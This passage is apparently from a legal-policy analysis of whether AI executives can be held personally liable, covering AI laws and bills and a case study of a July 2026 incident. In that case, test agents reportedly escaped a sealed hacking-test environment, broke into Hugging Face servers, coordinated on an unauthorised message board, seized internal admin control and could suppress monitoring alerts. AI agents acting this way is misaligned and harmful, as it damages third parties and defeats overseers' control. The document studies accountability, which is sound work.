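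Every version of the bill also required the developer to designate "senior personnel" to make sure that staff and contractors followed the safety plan, a weak form of the British practice of assigning each responsibility to a particular person. Under the final bill, the auditor had to assess whether those people had enough authority. No regulator had to approve them, and the bill attached no personal consequences to the role. If the plan had failed, the designation would mainly have helped investigators work out whom to question.

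Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

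## What do newer AI laws and bills demand of individuals?

Exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which does not require any officer to certify anything. Most later laws and bills on powerful AI models also place duties on the company and penalise only the company. The main exception is China, where regulators can fine individuals under older data laws that also apply to AI services. In the United States, the bill that Senators Hawley and Murphy announced in October 2026 might lead to executives being imprisoned, though probably not as often as Murphy suggests.

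| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who owes the duties | What an individual faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Frontier developers | No penalty for officers |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No penalty for officers |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Providers of AI models and systems, usually companies | No penalty for a company's managers, though someone must sign a declaration for high-risk systems |
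| China's generative AI rules | In force | Providers of AI services | Fines, and sometimes a ban from senior posts, under data laws |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, US | Bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Prison, if general criminal law connects her to the offence |
| FRONTIER Act, US | Bill, under revision | Frontier developers | No named officer in its rules on safety plans and audits |
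| GUARD Act, US | Bill | Companies that make chatbots | New crimes, described as crimes for companies |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | The companies whose leaders signed | Nothing enforceable |

### California and New York

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of revenue.

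SB 53's provisions on individuals mainly protect them. A developer may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report it internally. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing. An officer who ignores a report commits no offence under SB 53, but in a case under another law she would find it hard to claim that nobody had told her. The report would have put her on enquiry, in the language of section 37.

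New York's RAISE Act has similar rules, after amendments brought it closer to California's law. The state can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The penalties do not apply to the developer's officers.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. A provider can be a person, so an individual who sold her own AI system could be fined. An employee of a company that sells one would not be the provider. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

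The Act does require an individual's signature. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider must draw up a signed declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The declaration must give the signer's name and job, and state on whose behalf they signed. But the Act makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance once it has drawn up the declaration, and sets no penalty for the signer, who need not be senior. Providers of high-risk systems must also set out the responsibilities of management and other staff. This requirement is similar to British banks' statements of responsibilities, but weaker because no regulator approves the people. These rules do not cover the training of a general-purpose model as such. A voluntary EU code for those models gives more detail on who inside a company should be responsible for what.

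### China's fines on responsible people

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services rely on older laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information for most of their penalties. Under the personal information law, regulators can fine "directly responsible" managers and other staff as well as the company. In serious cases, they can fine individuals between 100,000 and 1 million yuan and ban them from serving as directors or senior managers for a period.

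The wording covers more people than section 37, because it includes junior staff who are directly responsible. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China used these laws to fine the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan over its handling of data. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each, the legal maximum. That was about $150,000 at the time, which is little to executives of a company that size, so a ban from office would probably have worried them more.

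The Didi case concerned personal data, and an AI company's leaders would face the same fines for the same kind of breach. It is less clear whether a regulator could impose those fines if an AI agent attacked another company's computers without taking personal information, because different laws cover different failures.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, does not fit AI agents well because it generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that this is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into anything. The Hawley-Murphy bill is meant to fill this gap, with separate tests for the people who build agents and the people who run them.

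Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to build reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew or had reason to know what the agent could do. Because the test concerns the agent's abilities, a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone foresaw a particular attack. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, published before the announcement, Hawley described a test that required the company to know. "Reason to know" is better, because a developer could avoid liability under an actual-knowledge test by never checking whether its agents could hack. Frontier developers that do check would usually have the required knowledge from their own results.

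Most of the argument in court would then be about which safeguards are reasonable. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that three US agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for handling incidents while companies train and test advanced agents. They include limiting the agents' access to tools and networks and keeping monitoring systems out of their reach. A jury could use these practices to judge a developer's safeguards, much as a British safety inspector uses recognised good practice. A developer that had left its monitoring software where the agents could switch it off would then struggle to show that its safeguards were reasonable.

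The operator's test is harder to interpret. According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Recklessness is a state of mind, and a court cannot judge an AI agent's state of mind. Hawley said users would be liable for deploying agents recklessly, which makes more sense. Suppose a small firm uses an agent to chase unpaid invoices, and the agent breaks into a customer's accounts system. On Hawley's version, the firm would be guilty only if it had seen a risk of this kind, for instance because the agent had already tried to break in once. If the test is whether the agent was reckless, the firm might be guilty just for knowing that the agent was running.

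The US and state attorneys general could also sue to block developers and operators who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. Hawley has said the bill would raise criminal penalties, but MeriTalk's reports give no figures. Currently, a first offence of breaking into a computer and recklessly damaging it can carry up to five years in prison.

### Would the bill send chief executives to prison?

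Murphy said that "the corporations and executives responsible for those AI agents" must answer for attacks. As MeriTalk describes the bill, it applies to developers and operators and does not single out any position within a company. If that is all it contains, prosecutors would have to use general criminal law to charge a chief executive.

Suppose Dana, the chief technology officer from the earlier example, reads a report that her company's agent has twice escaped from its test environment. Her engineers want to cut off its internet access, but she refuses because that would delay the release by a month. The agent later shuts down a hospital's emergency department, one of the harms Hawley has warned about. The company would very probably be guilty, because it had reason to know what the agent could do and had a fairly inexpensive safeguard available.

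Dana made the decision herself, so she is the sort of executive Murphy has in mind. Federal law punishes anyone who aids a crime, or wilfully causes another to commit it, as if they had committed it themselves. But American courts normally require that a person who aids a crime meant to help it happen, and Dana meant to release a product on time. It is unclear how someone could intend to help a company negligently leave out a safeguard, and her lawyers would emphasize this. A prosecutor might get further by arguing that Dana counted as a developer, but that would depend on the bill's definition.

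The chief executive, who never saw the report, would face even less legal risk. The responsible corporate officer doctrine could apply to her only if judges treated the offence like selling contaminated food. The *DeCoster* opinions suggest they would be reluctant to do so for a crime that carried years in prison.

Congress could settle the matter with a few words. The Clean Water Act, for example, says that for its criminal penalties a "person" includes "any responsible corporate officer". A clause like section 37, covering executives who consented to the company's offence or connived at it, would fit Murphy's stated aim better because it would apply to Dana but not to an executive whose staff had hidden the problem. Without such wording, his promise of prison for the heads of big AI companies is probably exaggerated.

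The bill was no closer to becoming law by December. In September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the senators would have to reintroduce theirs. They would then have a more favourable Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

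### Federal bills on companies and models

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is a more conventional regulatory bill. It defines a frontier developer as "an entity" that has trained a sufficiently large model. Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay an independent auditor each year to check that they had done so. The framework would describe the company's internal governance practices, but the company would choose who is in charge of them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which could perhaps include a named officer.

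One of the risks the bill covers is that a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The bill uses these crimes only to describe what the company must guard against, so nobody has to prove that the model, which has no guilty mind, committed one.

By December Trahan was revising the bill, possibly without Obernolte. The reported changes, none of which concerns executives, would expand incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help build new models, and override only weaker state laws.

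Anthropic's draft of a federal law, which Politico obtained in October, is also about companies and models. Outside evaluators would report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model, but only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and could kill or badly injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic replied that it would reconsider the thresholds and the wording on state laws. The draft would have displaced SB 53 and, if it displaced the whole law, ended the quarterly reports to officers and directors.

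The GUARD Act is narrower. It would ban AI companions for children and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also "create new crimes for companies" whose AI products for minors solicit or produce sexual content, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Unless the offence is worded to include executives, their liability would again depend on general criminal law.

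### The White House Accord

Chief executives have signed only one recent document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In it, the companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to test those controls. Internal teams would deal with the problems found, and an independent board committee would oversee the findings and the company's response.

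The Accord sets no penalty for breaking these promises. According to Krishnan, Senator Blumenthal objected that a company could simply choose to stop being "morally bound". Chief executives who signed the Accord also only made a promise about the future, whereas executives who sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act vouch for accounts that already exist.

The Accord also does not say who is qualified to carry out the audits, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. An auditor could therefore assess controls that its own firm helped design. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but she is right about these omissions. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would prohibit an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other.

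The board committee might matter more than the signatures. Its papers would record which dangers the directors had heard about and what they did about them, and a court could use those papers in a case under another law. The Accord would then increase directors' legal risk indirectly, but only at companies that kept the promise.

### Signatures that other laws already require

Some AI executives will soon have to sign registration statements because their companies want to sell shares to the public. Anthropic publicly filed its statement with the SEC on 26 October 2026. It includes a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company's chief executive, finance chief and most of its directors to sign the statement. If an important part of it is untrue or misleading, investors can sue each of them.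 An individual has a defence if she proves that she investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true.

Once a company is listed, its chief executive and chief financial officer must also sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. The section 302 certification covers statements about safety incidents in the company's reports to investors. An executive who knew that AI agents had attacked government websites, but certified a report describing the company's safeguards as fully effective, could face serious legal consequences.

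These laws protect investors, however, so a company could comply by describing a danger accurately and doing nothing about it. The filing lists the danger among its risk factors. Investors who object may be unable to remove the people in charge, because Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of shareholder votes and an independent trust can elect most of the board.

Executives also face personal risk when they give evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent incidents and the companies' safeguards, and has demanded that Anthropic executives testify. An executive who knowingly lied under oath about those safeguards would personally commit a crime, even if the Commission never proved a case against the company.

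## Could an AI executive be held personally liable for an incident like the July 2026 Hugging Face breach?

An AI executive probably could not have been held personally liable for the breach under the laws in force at the time. American hacking law requires that someone meant to break in, and British and Australian safety law protects people's health, which the breach does not seem to have harmed. Executives would have faced a considerably greater risk of liability if an agent had shut down a hospital system and a patient had died.

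### What happened and who knew

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents that were stuck got out and looked for answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found they had also reached five customer datasets, and puts the number of attacking agents at about 700.

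*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of a six-day METR investigation at OpenAI's premises. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. The investigators studied the agents, not OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI limited the period they could examine to 7 to 13 July. By then, people at the company had already made most of the decisions that matter for liability.

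OpenAI's own two accounts give the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to the hacking test, and they advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system, and took it offline |
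| 7 July | Staff restarted the hacking tests |
| 17 July | The day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | Staff connected the activity to the break-in, told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement |

OpenAI says the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. But its technical report also describes responders linking the 27 June alert to agents using an improvised message board, so some staff seem to have known about a message board in June. Executives received regular reports once the response was under way. The most important fact for personal liability is whether any of them had heard about the earlier warnings, and that does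 not seem to be public.

People at OpenAI had also decided to run the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its released products, to measure what the models could do without restraint. That was a sensible reason to switch off a safeguard that stops the agent, but it didn't justify failing to watch the agent closely. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Such a system could presumably have raised an alarm without affecting the test results.

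### The hacking statute and the officer doctrine

To be guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a person generally has to have broken into a computer intentionally. Some of its offences require only recklessness about the damage, but the break-in itself must still be intentional. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack the software in the test, which they were allowed to do. Nobody seems to have meant them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". An executive who approved the test could therefore have shown poor judgement without committing a hacking offence.

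One AI agent's written reasoning described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". If a human employee had written that and continued the attack for the company's benefit, American prosecutors could have charged OpenAI. But the law does not treat an AI agent as an employee. Even if courts adopted Diamantis's proposal to do so, that would make the company guilty, not its chief executive.

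American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the person must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken steps to avoid confirming it. The decision of 27 June is the closest example in OpenAI's account, but the resemblance is weak. The on-call staff investigated the alert rather than avoiding it, and the activity they examined was inside OpenAI's own systems, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

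The responsible corporate officer doctrine would remove the need to prove that an executive knew of the wrongdoing, but it applies only to offences that require no guilty mind. Hacking requires one, and no federal law punishes careless testing of AI models as the food and drug law punishes the sale of contaminated eggs. OpenAI's chief executive had at least as much power over its tests as John Park had over Acme's warehouses, but without such an offence, that power does not make him liable under the doctrine.

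### Safety duties

Section 3 of Britain's 1974 Act protects people from "risks to their health or safety". Copying code from a website does not ordinarily endanger anyone's health, so the company would probably have committed no offence, even if it had run the test in London. In that case, a director could not be liable under section 37, however careless they had been.

A prosecutor could argue, more ambitiously, that OpenAI exposed the public to a risk merely by running the test as it did, since section 3 does not require anyone to be hurt. Agents that could break into Hugging Face could perhaps have broken into a hospital or a water company, and OpenAI had not intended them to reach any of these.

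The House of Lords held in *Chargot* that the Act deals with material risks, not trivial or fanciful ones. The agents were looking for answers to a test, so they had little reason to access a hospital's systems. The prosecutor's argument would probably fail without evidence that they were likely to reach a system on which people's safety depended. A record of agents breaking into many unrelated systems would strengthen the argument.

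Australian officers' duties have the same limit, because the company's duty covers the health and safety of workers and others. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. If true, that may have broken other laws, but it didn't obviously endanger anyone's health.

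If the Australian duty covered data, a prosecutor would have a promising case, because due diligence includes taking reasonable steps to get warnings to people who will act on them. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know what that team or the on-call staff had seen. Tony Gibson's conviction in Auckland rested partly on a similar failure to learn what was really happening on the night shift. The prosecutor would still have to show that a particular executive should have noticed the poor reporting. In Gibson's case, the board had received a written warning about it.

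### What directors owe their own company

OpenAI Group PBC, which runs OpenAI's business, is registered in Delaware. Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly made illegal payments to doctors.

The shareholder has to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness. Directors act in bad faith if they make no real effort to set up a system that reports serious problems to them, or if they have one and knowingly ignore what they learn from it.

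For years these claims almost always failed. In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had seen worrying test results, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a lower Delaware court held that officers owe a similar duty of oversight for the parts of the business they run.

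Model safety is as central to OpenAI's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. But OpenAI's board has had a safety and security committee since 2024, which would probably defeat a claim that the directors had no system for overseeing safety. A claim that they knowingly ignored warnings would fail if the warnings never reached them. Such claims are also mostly about directors who let their company break the law, so the gap in hacking law weakens them too. If a shareholder did win, the directors would pay OpenAI, not Hugging Face.

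The board's position changed after July because it could no longer say it had not been warned. According to Xinhua, California states in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had made only 27 public. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A director who received those reports and let the same kind of test run again would have a much weaker defence to a Caremark claim.

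### If a patient had died

Suppose the agents had instead got into a hospital's network while looking for answers and shut down its drug records, and a nurse had then given a patient a medicine he was allergic to, killing him. Suppose also that people at OpenAI had known and decided the same things as in the actual incident.

The death would not make the responsible corporate officer doctrine apply, because there would still be no suitable offence. It would also make little difference to the hacking charge. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a life sentence for some hackers who cause a death, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the defendant intended to damage a computer.

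A California prosecutor could consider involuntary manslaughter, which does not require intent to hurt anyone. The prosecutor would have to prove that the executive was criminally negligent, which is far worse than making an ordinary mistake, and that the executive's own conduct caused the death. The executive's lawyers would argue that a test of hacking skill did not look like a danger to life, much as the judge in the ferry trial said the open doors had not seemed an obvious danger to the defendants. This argument might succeed for an executive who knew only that a test was taking place. It would be harder to make for one who had read the alert of 27 June, because by then there was evidence that the agents were probing systems outside their task.

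The death matters most in British and Australian law. If OpenAI had run the test in London, section 3 would clearly protect the hospital's patients, and the company would have to show that doing more was not reasonably practicable. OpenAI's own finding about the review system would make that difficult, because the company already had the software.

Prosecutors would then need to link a senior person to the offence under section 37. The on-call staff who let the test continue were almost certainly too junior. A head of research who had approved the test with no effective monitoring, and whose job included its safety, could well be guilty of neglect. The case against the chief executive would depend on whether anything should have prompted him to make enquiries. If the warnings never got past the on-call staff, he would be in much the same position as Anna when her plant manager wrongly reported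 that every valve had passed.

In Australia, the prosecutor could charge him over that same gap if he had not done enough to make sure such warnings reached him. The lack of warnings would help him less than in Britain, though he would face only a fine for an ordinary failure of due diligence.

The patient's family would have a better chance in a civil court. In *Frances T. v Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue the individual directors of her housing association. They had ordered her to disconnect her outdoor lights despite a crime wave, and she was attacked that night. A director can be personally liable for taking part in the harmful conduct, or for carelessly failing to deal with a danger they controlled and knew or should have known about. The court was dealing with physical injury, which it distinguished from purely financial loss, so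 an executive is more exposed to a lawsuit over the patient than to one over Hugging Face's repair bills.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, would help the family a little. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. OpenAI could argue, for example, that the hospital should have kept a backup of its drug records.

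AB 316 applies to civil claims, and criminal prosecutors would still have to prove a guilty mind wherever the offence requires one. AB 316 also does little to expose executives to liability, because it allows their best defence, which would be that other people at the company ran the test.

### Inquiries into the breach

As far as is known, no public inquiry had led to charges against an executive by December 2026. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment in July, so a confidential criminal investigation is possible.

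The publicly known inquiries mostly concern consumer protection. *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its controls had broken the state's consumer laws. Iowa's attorney general leads a group of fifteen states that have demanded information from the company, and a Federal Trade Commission official described the agency's inquiry as a search for dangers to consumers, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

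Consumer law is hard to apply to an internal test. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the company as having "released" an experimental model, but the model that did most of the damage was for internal use only. The authorities have a stronger case over what OpenAI told the public about its safety. If an executive made any of those statements herself, knowing it was false, she could be at risk of personal liability even without any role in the test.

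Senator Hawley has come closest to blaming individuals. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" when he opened his inquiry on 10 September. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (TechSpot, 2026) says he wanted the chief executive, Sam Altman, to answer sixteen questions. A senator can't charge anyone, and recklessness would not be enough under the current hacking statute, but Altman's answers would be evidence of what he knew and when he learned it.

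### Who the lawsuits name

Two civil suits deal directly with the breach. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in late September. The suit alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, switched off safeguards and then failed to supervise the agents, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST claims it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's hacking law also generally requires a knowing act, so LASST faces a difficulty similar to a federal prosecutor's.

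California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* avoids much of this difficulty by alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

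The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and a hundred unnamed "Does" whom the state could identify later. The Does could include an executive, since California courts can hold individuals liable for unfair practices they personally took part in. But plaintiffs in California routinely add unnamed defendants, so the Does are only weak evidence that Bonta has an executive in mind. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. The court could count many more violations, but the court orders Bonta has asked for would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

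The suits that name Altman are about ChatGPT. Florida sued him and five OpenAI entities in June, before the breach, on claims including negligence and deceptive trade practices. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state can seek up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman "personally liable" for reckless and wilful conduct as founder and chief executive. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October over the chatbot's advice and its effect on children (Brewer, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, 2026). Both suits allege physical harm to users of a product that OpenAI sold to the public and that Altman had publicly spoken for. A plaintiff suing over the breach would have much less to connect him to it.

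On 28 September, Florida asked the court hearing its case to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The request still seemed to be pending in late October. If the judge granted it and Altman disobeyed, the court could punish him for contempt, and Florida would not have to prove that he had wanted an agent to attack anyone.

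California's suit could have a similar effect, although it doesn't name him. An injunction against a company generally binds the officers who know about it. If Bonta won an order restricting how OpenAI tests its agents, an executive who knowingly let a forbidden test go ahead could be fined or jailed for contempt, but only for tests run after the order.

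## Which people at an AI developer should carry the responsibility?

A court order restricting OpenAI's tests would bind the officers who knew about it, but it would not settle which of them should already have been monitoring the tests. Legislators could assign that duty to at least six candidates at any large developer: the chief executive, the head of research or technology, the head of safety, the security chief, the engineer leading a training run, and the board. If they choose badly, the law will punish someone who could not have prevented the harm.

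### What the job must come with

The cases from other industries suggest that a person should carry responsibility only if she has the authority to stop the work, access to the facts, control of money and staff, and enough time in the post.

American prosecutors could win a conviction against John Park because he had the power to clean up Acme's warehouse. The equivalent at an AI developer is the power to stop a training run or a test immediately, without a superior's approval. An adviser doesn't have that power, even if the company usually follows her advice.

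The person responsible must receive the facts or be able to get them. Tony Gibson relied on a database that missed what the night shift was doing. At an AI developer, the important facts are alerts, test logs and the doubts of individual engineers. A two-page summary from the team that ran the test is a poor substitute for these.

Control over money and staff matters because safety work competes with other work for them. South Korea's Supreme Court looks for whoever has the final say over organisation, staff and budget. At an AI developer, computing power belongs on that list, since a safety team without it can't run its own tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

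A fair law would consider how long an executive has been in the job. The bookshop manager in *Boal* had been in charge for a week. A new head of research inherits models, test environments and staff that she did not choose, so the law would give her time to inspect them. It would also keep her predecessor answerable for his decisions, as happened to Gibson and to Carlos Abarca of TSB. Otherwise an executive could escape liability by changing jobs before an accident.

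### How the candidates compare

Job titles and powers differ between companies. At a typical developer the candidates would probably compare like this.

| Candidate | Can stop the work | Gets the facts | Controls money and staff | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Only what others pass up, unless she asks | Yes | Usually long |
| Chief technology or research officer | Usually | Most of them | Yes, for research | Varies |
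| Head of safety | Often can only advise | Those about risk, if other teams cooperate | Her own team only | Depends on the chief executive |
| Security chief | Can cut off a network | Those about containment | Yes, for security | Varies |
| Lead of a training run | Can pause that run | The most detailed | No | Until the run ends |
| Board or its safety committee | Sometimes | What managers report | Approves the overall budget | Usually long, but part-time |

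The chief executive lacks only information, and she can order people to give it to her. The lead of a training run knows more than anyone about the model's latest behavior, but others decide what computers, staff and deadline she gets. She is close to the "underlings" whom the Court of Appeal wanted to protect.

The security chief is a strong candidate to carry responsibility for containment, because if agents escape a test environment that was supposed to be sealed, her work has failed. But she may know little about how the model behaves, and nobody should expect her to judge whether the test was worth running.

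The head of research or technology has the best combination of power and knowledge. But the company also judges her by how capable its models are and how soon they are released, which gives her a reason to accept risks that someone else might refuse.

### Who decides at the labs today

Three documents set out who decides at the leading American developers: Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind. The table adds details from the companies' other publications.

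| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A council reviews research, but the framework names no decision-maker |
| Release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI Leadership, advised by the same group | Launch Review forum |
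| Oversight | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee | AGI Futures Council |

Anthropic comes closest to naming a person to carry the responsibility. Since its first policy in 2023, it has promised to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the policy, checks whether it gets enough resources and receives reports that staff have broken it. If a report is about the officer, at least one board member must receive it too.

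The chief executive and this officer together make the final decision on each Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's models and weighs them against the benefits. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. The board and the Trust must also approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger because competitors' models are just as risky. A second opinion is sensible here because a company under pressure will find this argument attractive.

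Anthropic publishes Risk Reports only every three to six months, but a dangerous test can start at any time. It reviews some decisions about internal models afterwards, in the next report. The officer's duty to approve "relevant" development decisions might cover a single test, depending on how the officer reads that word. Anthropic has also loosened its internal review of the reports. In the February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promised that "separate internal reviewers" would criticise each draft. In the July version, it promises only comprehensive internal feedback, which could come from the drafters' colleagues.

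At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from several departments, recommends safeguards, and "OpenAI Leadership" can accept or reject its advice. A personal liability law would have to name a person instead. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the board's committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. But that power gives little protection against an accident while the company is testing a model it never meant to release, such as the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

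The framework does require safeguards during development for models in its most dangerous category, "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged the growing risks of developing and testing models internally, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new framework.

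According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the company's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and a vice president, Helen King, co-chair its Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects. A separate Launch Review forum decides whether to approve model releases. Google (2026) also describes an AGI Futures Council made up of Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. An outsider can't tell which of these three bodies could stop a test.

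The governance section of Google's framework is one paragraph, which says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but doesn't name anyone. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, calls the section thin. The framework also requires deployment safeguards against misuse, such as filters and monitoring, only when Google releases a model to outsiders. It would not require them for a team testing a model's hacking skills inside Google, though other company rules might.

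### The nearest person takes the blame

So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to work out who is responsible for the result, so some people escape blame they deserve and others are blamed unfairly. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". His examples include the banking crisis and the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, according to *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024).

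Anthropic shows unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. This makes it harder for the company to hide a danger, and any of these employees can complain. But seeing the reports doesn't make any of them responsible for acting, and each could reasonably assume that someone else had raised the problem.

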